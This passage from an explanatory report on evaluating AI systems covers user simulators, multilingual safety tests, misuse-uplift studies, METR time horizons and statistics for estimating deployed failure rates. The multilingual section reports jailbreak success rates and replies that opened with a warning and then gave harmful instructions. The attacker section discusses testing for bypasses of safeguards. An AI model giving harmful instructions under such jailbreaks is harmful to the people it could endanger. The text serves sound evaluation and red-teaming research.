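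The simulator was too optimistic, and it was also of little use for identifying which scenarios people find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on the level of care, real participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher, depending on the model. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real scores.

Simulation can also be more accurate for some groups than for others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 online shopping tasks, such as returning an order, with an AI agent. They grouped the tasks into six difficulty levels by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer. For each level, they calculated the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. They then averaged these differences,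 giving more weight to levels where people had completed more tasks.

With American participants, the average difference was 15.1 percentage points. Comparing overall scores would have hidden most of it, because the simulations underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. Averaged over the six levels, the agent succeeded in 50 percent of tasks with simulated customers and 45.2 percent with Americans. But on the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 31 percent of real ones. On tasks where the simulated rate was 60 percent, the real rate was 39 percent. Some of this may be chance, since the researchers used only five simulated runs to assign each task to a level.

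| American participants | Agent's success rate | Average error of the simulation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |

The gap between the two dialects remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI, although the last row is based on only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A company that tested only with simulated customers would have missed the dialect gap, and its results would have been least accurate for the people the agent served worst.

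Researchers are collecting real conversations to check simulators against. *SimulatorArena* (2025) contains 909 conversations, about half on mathematics tutoring and half on writing documents. Neither kind resembles a conversation with a worried patient, so the symptom-advice company would need its own set. Some developers also train simulators on recorded conversations. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) raises the possibility that the choice of recordings affects both how the simulated user behaves and what evaluators conclude about the assistant.

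### The same advice for different people

Graders can also misjudge answers when they don't know who asked the question. In *Safe for Whom*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 48 questions about health and personal finance that anyone might ask. Professionals in the two fields invented profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable person had several problems at once, such as debt, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

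Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without any information about the user and once with a user profile. The answers averaged about 5 (safe) without a profile, but the same answers averaged about 3 (somewhat unsafe) when the profile described a highly vulnerable person. Scores for health advice to people of medium vulnerability dropped to about 4, while scores for people of low vulnerability stayed the same or rose.

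Users might close this gap themselves by mentioning their circumstances. To test this, the researchers asked 100 regular chatbot users per topic to rank 14 facts about themselves, such as income, by how likely they were to include them in a question. Ten professionals ranked the same facts by their importance for safe advice. For health, the two top-five lists shared 4.5 facts on average, so people said they would mention nearly all the facts the professionals ranked highest. But when the researchers added five of these facts to the questions, the scores for highly vulnerable people rose only from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile.

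The exact scores are uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not check the model's ratings against those of experts. A language model that reads a list of someone's hardships may mark down any advice. People may also share less in practice than they say they would. Still, the problem with graders is easy to fix. The company can attach a short patient profile to each test case, covering pregnancy, other illnesses, living situation and distance from a hospital, and have doctors grade the advice for that person. It should include some profiles that make no medical difference, to check whether graders become stricter whenever they see a profile.

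### Languages

Twelve percent of the assistant's conversations will be in languages other than English. Safety training can be less effective outside English, especially in languages with little training data and in messages that mix languages, according to the *Issue Brief on Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

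*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI testing institutes jointly tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The testers translated English prompts about privacy, violent and nonviolent crime, and intellectual property, as well as jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). People then judged whether each response was acceptable.

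On average, 14.9 percent of one model's responses and 26.3 percent of the other's were unacceptable. Results were usually slightly better in English than in the other languages, which stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of it, but on privacy the English results were worse than those in several other languages. A language model also graded the responses, and its disagreement with the human graders varied widely.

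| Language | What the human graders found | Disagreement with the AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| French | Under 10% unacceptable on ordinary harmful requests, about 80% on one kind of jailbreak | 8.3% |
| Japanese | About 50% unacceptable on jailbreaks for at least one model | 18.9% |
| Korean | About 50% unacceptable on jailbreaks for at least one model | 6.7% |
| Kiswahili | About 50% unacceptable on jailbreaks for at least one model | 5% or less |
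| Farsi | In 21 of 496 cases, acceptable in English but not in Farsi | 8.9% |
| Telugu | Some incoherent replies; some warnings followed by harmful instructions | 15.0% |
| Mandarin Chinese | Some warnings followed by harmful instructions | 10.6% |

The rows do not rank the languages, because some languages were tested on only part of the prompt set, most had very few human graders, and the results come from a single run. The last column matters for anyone who automates grading, because a grader that disagrees with people in 15 percent of Telugu cases cannot by itself support a claim that fewer than 1 percent of answers are dangerous. The automated grader often accepted responses because they opened with a warning, even though harmful details followed.

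A safety score can also miss failures that matter to users. One model answered half the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, which doesn't help a patient who can't read English. The Farsi prompts were formal, but people may write to a chatbot in informal Farsi, which differs substantially.

The institutes later tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), failure rates ranged from about 43 to 67 percent across languages for one model and from 65 to 86 percent for the other. English was safest overall, but only because of the first model, and no language was consistently worst. With 156 tasks for each combination of model and language, a failure rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

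Translating an English test is cheap, but the result keeps English names, laws and ways of asking. Native speakers can write their own prompts instead. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report* appears alongside news of a challenge in which more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes, in English and regional languages. For the assistant, having a few dozen Portuguese speakers describe the same illnesses in their own words would be more informative than translating the whole English test.

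### Attackers

For misuse, the relevant users are the people who would try to cause harm. They may have months to spend, other sources of help and a strong reason to keep trying after a refusal.

The most skilled attackers matter more than the average one, because anyone who finds a way around a safeguard can publish it. Suppose 2 percent of attackers are skilled enough to find a particular bypass. If the company hires 50 testers with the same range of skill as the attackers, there is a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of them can find it. Testers of safeguards should therefore be more skilled than typical attackers.

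Evaluators cannot recruit real attackers to measure how much a model would help them, so they recruit stand-ins. Studies of novices can show whether a model would enable more people to do something dangerous, while studies of experts can show whether it would help the few who are already close to succeeding. A model that doesn't help novices may still save an expert months of work.

How much people gain from a language model can depend on their training. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Students with the model got the main diagnosis right 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without it. In a separate experiment, members of the British public had gained nothing from chatbots. The two experiments used different cases and questions, so expertise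 may not explain the whole difference, but an evaluator who had run only one of them would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other group.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) had novices attempt tasks in a physical laboratory, with or without language models. Access to the models did not raise the share of people who finished the tasks, though it seemed to help them get further. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. According to the paper, benchmarks written by experts in technical language may overstate how useful a model is to untrained people. The result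 applies to mid-2025 models and the time the participants had, but an attacker might have a newer model and longer to practise.

The word "novice" can cover people with different skills. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used it for ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, and also for 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program. All were new to biology, but only the second group did the coding tasks, so the coding results are weak evidence about people who cannot program.

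### Randomized trials and cheaper substitutes

A randomized trial is the best way to find out what access to a model changes, because researchers assign that access at random. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for such trials. Researchers should state which people, tasks, setting and version of the AI their findings cover, including whether participants were novices or experts and how familiar they were with AI. They should keep the model version fixed and use a stricter significance threshold than usual, 0.005, before announcing a new effect.

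Evaluators should also check whether the control group used AI anyway. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 20 to 40 percent, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate then rises to 25 percent, and the apparent benefit shrinks from 20 percentage points to 15. In a misuse study, this error makes the model look safer than it is.

Trials can be inexpensive. Bean's team paid its 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, excluding the doctors' time and other costs. The company can combine a trial with other evidence.

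| Who takes part | Cost | Realism | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users in a supervised pilot | High, since doctors must watch and follow up | Real illness, worry and wording | Too few emergencies; supervision prevents some harm |
| Recruited participants | A few pounds each, plus the cost of writing cases | Real people with invented illnesses | Calmer than patients; often drawn from people who do online studies |
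| Simulated users | Very low | Often poor | Too articulate, too alike, and less accurate for some groups |
| Expert raters | High per hour, but few needed | Good on medicine, poor on users' behavior | Assume the user gave all the facts and understood the answer |

Simulated users are good for finding obvious faults early, since a dangerous answer to a plausible message needs fixing whether a person or a simulator wrote the message. To estimate how often such answers occur, the company needs to test with real people. It should recruit extra members of small or vulnerable groups, then use the deployment weights to correct the overall figure for their overrepresentation.

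## Difficulty: testing at the level the model will face

Forensic laboratories prefer easy proficiency tests, according to the head of a firm that sells such tests. When laboratories disagree about a sample, they tend to blame the test, even if the sample closely resembles real casework, so a firm that sells hard samples can expect complaints.

Easy tests provide little evidence about performance on hard cases. PCAST pointed out that passing a test on DNA from one person does not show that an analyst can handle mixtures. Its addendum says more generally that a study establishes a method's reliability only within the range of problems it included. For a method used to identify someone who left 1 percent of the DNA in a complex mixture, PCAST would want a study that had tested the method on such mixtures.

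Evaluators can make a test too easy without noticing, because they usually report an average score, which rises with the share of easy cases. For example, if the symptom-advice assistant chooses the right level of care in 99 percent of clear cases and 60 percent of confusing ones, it averages 91 percent on a test where one case in five is confusing and 95 percent on a test where one in ten is.

Burden notes that a system scoring 80 percent is probably better than one scoring 50, but both could be poor if all the tasks were trivial. Two systems that both score 99 percent may also differ greatly, because the test had nothing hard enough to separate them. Burden would rather describe a maze-solving program by the largest maze it can reliably solve than by the share of mazes it solved. Adding small mazes to the test raises that share but doesn't change the size of the largest maze the program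 can solve.

This only works if tasks rated harder are also harder for the system. Burden considers a chess program that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur. Its results against strong players would not predict its results against weak ones, so the evaluator would need a measure of difficulty other than the opponent's rating.

### Three ways to measure difficulty

The most intuitive measure of difficulty is the time a skilled person needs, such as an hour for an expert. But timing people is expensive, and some tasks are long without being hard. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could work on them in parallel.

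Timing can also mislead when people fail. A doctor might read a vague description of a heart attack and wrongly decide within a minute that it is indigestion. If the company counts only the doctors who answered correctly, it should also record how many did not, or a case that most doctors get wrong could look easy.

Alternatively, someone can read each task and rate what it demands, such as specialist knowledge or several steps of reasoning. Nobody has to attempt the task first, so the company can rate messages from its pilot even when it doesn't know what was wrong with the patient. The ratings are useful only if they predict which cases the assistant gets wrong.

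Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, estimates difficulty from test results. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty on the same scale. The natural logarithm of the odds of success equals the ability minus the difficulty. For example, a model with ability 2 has a 73 percent chance on a task of difficulty 1 and a 27 percent chance on a task of difficulty 3. Software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the observed results. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty.

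Estimating a task's difficulty from models' results requires no human timing, but it does require results from several models on each task. If every model solves a task, or none does, the results show only that its difficulty lies outside the range of those models. A task with a wrong official answer will look extremely hard. The method also cannot rate the difficulty of a new patient's message until several models have answered it and someone has established the right answer.

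The company could combine the methods by timing doctors on 200 test cases, running several models on the same cases, and checking whether the models fail the cases that take doctors longest. If they do, the company can use doctors' times to estimate the difficulty of pilot messages that no other model has seen.

### From difficulty to expected success

Once tasks have a difficulty, an evaluator can fit a curve that relates it to success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula that METR uses:

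log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here *p* is the model's probability of success and *t* is the time a skilled person needs. More capable models have a higher α, and each doubling of *t* lowers the logarithm of the odds of success by β. The model succeeds half the time when the right-hand side is zero, at *t* = 2^(α/β). This value is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors have timed cases for the symptom-advice assistant, and the fitted curve has α = 4 and β = 1 with time in minutes. The horizon is then 2⁴, or 16 minutes. The company plans to release the assistant to the public, and a hospital wants to use the same version in a clinic for patients whose symptoms have puzzled other doctors.

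| Time a doctor needs | Chance of the right level of care | Share of cases, public app | Share of cases, hospital clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 70% | 10% |
| 4 minutes | 88% | 25% | 20% |
| 16 minutes | 50% | 5% | 40% |
| 64 minutes | 12% | 0% | 30% |
| Expected success | – | 93% | 51% |

The assistant would choose the right level of care for 93 percent of the public's cases and 51 percent of the clinic's. A test with equal numbers of one-minute and four-minute cases would also give 93 percent, which the hospital could easily mistake for a forecast. These figures count both needless hospital trips and dangerous advice as failures, so they can't be compared with the company's 1 percent limit on dangerous advice.

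A 50 percent horizon of 16 minutes does not mean that a hospital can safely rely on the assistant for cases up to that length, because the assistant is wrong on half the cases that take a doctor 16 minutes. On the same curve, it reaches 80 percent success only on cases that take a doctor about 6 minutes or less, and 99 percent only on cases of about 40 seconds or less.

### METR's time horizons

METR has applied this method to AI agents since March 2025, mostly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average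 would. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits the curve.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the 50 percent horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with answers that testers can check.

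METR also tested models on tasks that are hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the 27-hour figure does not cover these tasks.

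METR compares an agent's horizon of 27 hours to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in 27 hours, because its tasks need no background knowledge of a particular project. Someone who already knows the project would be faster, so the horizon doesn't mean that the agent can replace an experienced employee for 27 hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent works alone for 27 hours, since agents usually finish much faster than people.

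Tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models that Nguyen and Fithian analyzed, a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result 83 percent of the time. The figure would have been about 60 percent if each attempt had depended only on the task's length and chance. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore usually add new tasks before rerunning old ones.

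Real work can be harder than the test tasks suggest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced time horizons, found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform on the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A single time horizon for "AI research" would hide that difference.

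*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses these data to criticize time horizons. Naam calculates that, for the same models, benchmark-based estimates of the time horizon at 80 percent success are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. By this calculation, the OpenAI horizon is only about 12 minutes. The agents still completed almost half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so success there seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer, with many failures on short ones.

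The ratios are rough. Naam converted the models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks through item response theory, instead of using horizons measured by METR. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible, which would lower success at every length. But the direction of the gap agrees with other evidence. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do. None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Anyone who plans to deploy a model on their own work should time and score a sample of that work, and use METR's figures mainly to compare models.

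### Rating what a task demands

Measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a human reduces it to one number, which is a problem when tasks are hard in different ways. A medical exam question may require rare knowledge, while a worried patient's message may require only basic knowledge but depend on the assistant noticing the one detail that matters and working out what the patient has left unsaid.

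Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate tasks on 18 scales. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds, as well as several kinds of knowledge. A language model rates the tasks using a detailed written guide for each scale, where 0 means the task makes no demand on the ability and higher levels mean greater demands. An evaluated model's results on the rated tasks then give its ability on each scale.

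The exam question and the patient's message might get these ratings (the numbers are invented):

| Scale | Exam question | Patient's message |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of medicine | 5 | 2 |
| Identifying relevant information | 1 | 4 |
| Understanding other minds | 0 | 3 |

The two cases are hard in different ways. An assistant that answers every such exam question has shown that it has enough medical knowledge for the patient's message, but not that it can pick out the relevant detail. If the company rates both its test cases and its pilot messages, it can see which scales reach higher levels in real use than in the test, and write test cases at those levels.

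Zhou and colleagues also use the ratings to predict whether a model will succeed on an individual task. They train a separate program, called an assessor, on the demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They report that it predicts well on unseen tasks, including new kinds of task and new benchmarks. An overall benchmark score cannot predict which tasks a model will succeed on, because it is the same for every task in the benchmark. Unlike difficulty estimated purely from results, the demand levels also do not depend on which models or people took the test.

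*Scales++* (2025) later used 16 of these dimensions, rated from 0 to 5 by OpenAI's GPT-4o, to choose small subsets of benchmark tasks and reduce computing costs. A company that pays doctors to grade each answer would save a good deal of money by using a smaller set that still covers the range of demands.

The scales describe abilities that make sense to people, but a model may fail for other reasons, such as the format of the prompt. The language model that rates the cases can also make mistakes. The company should have doctors rate some cases independently and check whether the assistant fails more often on cases with higher ratings. If it doesn't, the scales may be missing whatever makes cases hard for the assistant.

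### How hard the test has to be

The right range of difficulty depends on the claim. For a claim about reliability, the company needs the same mix of easy and hard cases as in deployment, or enough cases at each level to correct for a different mix. To estimate the deployment mix, it can take a random sample of pilot messages and have doctors rate their difficulty or time how long they take to answer. The test doesn't need very hard cases that users never bring, but leaving out the hardest 5 percent of real cases could affect the claim a great deal, because failures are most frequent there.

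To show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, a developer has to test it on tasks as hard as the harmful act, even if people rarely attempt that act. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot break into a certain kind of company network. Breaking in takes a skilled attacker about 40 hours. If the hardest test exercise would take that attacker 4 hours and the model solves it, the test cannot support the claim. The developer has to find harder exercises or drop the claim.

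If the model fails the 4-hour exercises after serious efforts to help it succeed, that is some evidence that it would also fail the 40-hour break-in. Exercises that take 200 hours would be a poor test, because a model could fail all of them and still manage the break-in. The most informative test combines tasks about as hard as the real act with some easier ones that show how far the model can get.

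Low success rates also matter more for misuse. On a curve with β = 1, a model with a 4-hour horizon would succeed about 3.5 percent of the time at a 40-hour task. That would be useless to an employer, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If the attempts were independent, 100 of them would have a 97 percent chance of producing at least one success. In practice the chance would be lower, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, as GPT-5's did. The developer should still report how often the model succeeded at all, as well as its 50 percent horizon.

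An attacker may not need the model's help with the whole attack. Someone who can do 30 hours of a 40-hour attack alone only needs help with the remaining 10, which may be the easiest or the hardest part. The developer should test each stage of the attack as well as the whole.

### Beyond the hardest tested task

Evaluators often want to know how a model would do on tasks harder than any in the test. Extending the fitted curve to those tasks works only if success keeps falling at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian checked this rate on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models, using item response theory to estimate how difficult each task was for the models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take over most of the range, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose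 horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

A straight line drawn through that flat stretch gives wrong predictions for models with horizons in or near it. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why tasks longer than the existing ones should follow the line, and the curve could flatten or steepen again. The method can also fail in a new field. When METR tried it on video understanding, how long a task took people had little relation to whether models succeeded at it.

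The company can check for this before it extends its own curve, by fitting the curve to only the one-minute and four-minute cases and predicting the result for the 16-minute cases. If the prediction is 50 percent and the assistant gets 30 percent, the company has no basis for a forecast at 64 minutes. If the prediction is right, the forecast is more plausible but still a linking assumption, and the company should say so.

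People also extend the trend over time to predict what future models will do. This has worked better, though forecasters have been too cautious. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend alone implied somewhat less than 20. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The 27-hour figure from November exceeded the forecast more than a month before the end of the year, although on a different set of tasks. A developer that assumes its next model will still be too weak for a dangerous task should allow for a similar underestimate.

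Estimates get less precise as models approach the top of a test. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were long enough to show where the model would start to fail. Until METR added harder tasks, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Analysis choices also matter more near the top of a test. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent but had less effect on earlier ones.

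The human times are also least certain for the longest tasks. METR's enlarged collection, released in January (METR 2026), had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks over eight hours and used estimates for the rest. In March, METR calculated that correcting for errors in human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, but it could not rule out no change or a reduction of up to 60 percent.

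*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every horizon, so the growth rate stays the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the growth rate, for instance if METR had assigned its best people to the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

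Hard tasks are also more difficult to score correctly. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* reports that a scoring bug in one of METR's task collections led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percent. Even a few faulty tasks make very high reliability impossible to demonstrate. If 2 percent of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores only 98 percent. METR gives faulty tasks as one reason for not reporting a 99 percent horizon, the length of task a model can complete 99 percent of the time. To measure that, METR would also need many more tasks, most of them very short.

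For the symptom-advice assistant, the hardest cases are often those where doctors disagree about the right level of care. Dropping them because they have no agreed answer would make the test easier than the deployment, like a proficiency test that contains only samples on which laboratories agree. The company can instead keep these cases and use the patient's eventual diagnosis to decide whether the advice was dangerous. Where the diagnosis doesn't settle this, several doctors can grade the advice independently, and the company can report these cases separately with the range of grades.

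## Calculating what test results imply for deployment

Suppose the company has tested the symptom-advice assistant on 1,000 cases, and doctors found dangerous advice in six of them, or 0.6 percent. The company's limit is 1 percent, but that limit applies to the conversations people will have with the assistant once it is deployed. Of the test cases, 900 were short questions in English, and none was a vaguely described emergency, so the company has to work out what its results imply for those conversations.

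### Reweighting the results

The company expects 60,000 of every 100,000 conversations to be short questions in English. In the test, the assistant gave dangerous advice in 3 of 900 such cases, or 0.33 percent, so the company can expect dangerous advice in about 200 of the 60,000. It can do the same calculation for each of its other strata.

| Stratum | Share of use | Test cases | Failures | Failure rate | Expected failures per 100,000 conversations |
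|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions in English | 60% | 900 | 3 | 0.33% | 200 |
| Long conversations in English | 25% | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 625 |
| Other languages | 12% | 20 | 1 | 5% | 600 |
| Vaguely described emergencies | 3% | 0 | – | Unknown | 0 to 3,000 |
| All | 100% | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% in the test | 1,425 to 4,425 |

The tested strata alone account for 1,425 failures, or about 1.4 percent of all conversations. The raw failure rate was lower because short English questions, where the assistant does best, made up 90 percent of the test but will make up only 60 percent of use.

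Written as a formula, the calculation is

deployed failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where each *w* is a stratum's deployment weight and each *p* is its failure rate. If nobody has tested a stratum, its *p* could be anything from 0 to 1, so the stratum can add anything from zero to its whole weight. The emergencies make up only 3 percent of use, but that is three times the company's limit. The estimate for the whole deployment therefore runs from 1.4 to 4.4 percent.

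When evidence supports only a range of values, Mukundan and colleagues ask whether the proposed action remains justified throughout the range. Here the company's claim of a rate below 1 percent fails even at the lower end. If the tested strata had contributed only 0.4 percent, the range would have run from 0.4 to 3.4 percent, and the company would still have needed to test some emergencies before making that claim. The weights are also uncertain. If emergencies made up 4 percent of use, and short questions correspondingly less, the top of the range would rise to 5.4 percent.

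Survey researchers call this kind of correction post-stratification. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) applies it to benchmark prompts rewritten in different writing styles. Some rewrites failed, and because the success rate varied with question difficulty, the rewritten set could contain too many easy questions. The paper corrects for this by grouping the questions by difficulty and restoring each group's original share of the set.

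Rough weights may be enough for comparing models. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) weighted the subjects of MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, in three ways, which changed the models' scores but not their ranking. The symptom-advice company needs better weights than someone choosing between two models, because its claim is about the size of the failure rate.

### Why the calculation needs a linking assumption

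The calculation assumes that, within each stratum, users' conversations fail as often as test cases. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) expresses this assumption as a "covariate-shift model". The mix of cases may change between testing and deployment, but cases with the same characteristics must be equally likely to fail in both.

As Kaur argues, a clean test sets no limit on failures in deployment without such an assumption. Suppose, for example, that the assistant fails whenever a patient mentions a recent operation, and never otherwise. The company draws its test from a source where 1 case in 10,000 mentions a recent operation, then sells the assistant to a surgical ward where 99 percent of conversations do. A test of 1,000 cases would find no failures about 90 percent of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), but the assistant would fail in 99 percent of conversations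 on the ward.

Dividing the traffic into strata reduces this problem, but a stratum can still contain hidden differences. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested three small models on school mathematics problems, generating about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. In a problem about juggling, 82 percent of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Most evaluators would have put all the versions in one stratum, and a tester who wrote ten of them by hand would probably have missed 2/7.

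If the company draws its long conversations at random from the pilot, troublesome kinds will appear in the test about as often as in the pilot, even if nobody has identified them. The company then only has to assume that later users resemble pilot users. If doctors wrote the cases, it also has to justify assuming that they are as difficult as real ones. To check this, it could also test a small random sample from the pilot and compare the failure rates.

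### How uncertain the estimate is

The estimate of 1.4 percent depends heavily on two failures in 80 cases and one in 20. For each stratum, the company can use the exact binomial method to calculate the highest failure rate compatible with the results at 95 percent confidence.

| Stratum | Failures | Upper bound on failure rate | Contribution at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions in English | 3 of 900 | 0.86% | 0.5 points |
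| Long conversations in English | 2 of 80 | 7.7% | 1.9 points |
| Other languages | 1 of 20 | 21.6% | 2.6 points |
| Vaguely described emergencies | None tested | 100% | 3.0 points |

These contributions add up to 8 percent. Each of the three calculated bounds has up to a 5 percent chance of being too low, so a company that wants 95 percent confidence in all three at once has to calculate each at about 98.3 percent confidence. The total then rises to about 9.2 percent. The company has not shown that the assistant breaks the limit either, because lower bounds calculated in the same way add up to only 0.2 percent.

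Evaluators often use a quicker method based on the central limit theorem, which assumes that the error in an average follows a bell curve. For the tested strata, it gives a failure rate of 1.4 percent, plus or minus 1.4 points. Before rounding, the lower end is slightly below zero, which is impossible for a failure rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the method for fewer than a few hundred data points. In its simulations with groups of related questions, only a Bayesian method that modeled the groups produced intervals that contained the true value as often as claimed at every sample size.

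The company can also calculate an effective sample size, which is the number of conversations drawn at random from actual use that would give an equally precise estimate. Each test case gets a weight equal to its stratum's share of use divided by the number of cases in that stratum. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of these weights, divided by the sum of their squares:

0.97² / (0.60²/900 + 0.25²/80 + 0.12²/20) ≈ 495

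The 1,000 cases therefore provide about as much information as 495 random conversations from the 97 percent of use that the test covered. This formula assumes that the system fails at the same rate in every stratum. In this test, it failed most often in the least-tested strata. If the observed rates are right, the 1,000 cases provide only about as much information as 250 random conversations.

The company should spend its next testing money on emergencies. If 100 emergency cases produced no failures, the upper bound on the emergency failure rate would fall to about 3 percent, and the most that emergencies could add to the overall failure rate would fall from 3 percentage points to 0.09. The company should then test more cases in other languages. At the observed failure rates, one more of these cases reduces the variance of the estimate about seven times as much as one more long English conversation,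 and about 1,100 times as much as one more short English question.

More testing may also confirm that the assistant fails in 2.5 percent of long conversations and 5 percent of those in other languages, in which case the company has to improve it or restrict its use.

### When a test finds no failures

If an assistant fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* random ones all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound after a clean test is the failure rate at which such a result would have had only a 5 percent chance:

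(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100 clean cases, it gives a bound of 3 percent, the figure PCAST uses, and for 1,000 it gives about 0.3 percent.

To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, the company needs 299 test cases with no failures, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The cases have to be a random sample of actual use. If they were all short English questions, the bound would apply only to questions of that kind.

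The company also has to choose the number of cases before it starts testing. With one failure, it would need 473 cases to support the same bound. If it discarded the results and started again after every failure, it would eventually get 299 clean cases even from an assistant that fails 1 percent of the time, because each attempt has a 5 percent chance of producing them.

The rule assumes independent cases, but testers often write many versions of the same prompt, and a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the next one safely. The earlier correction for several conversations from one user also applies to several versions of one prompt. Statisticians call its divisor, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, the design effect. If the correlation *r* is 0.1, ten versions of each prompt (*m* = 10) give a design effect of 1.9, and the company needs about 570 clean prompts instead of 299. With 25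 versions, it needs about 1,020.

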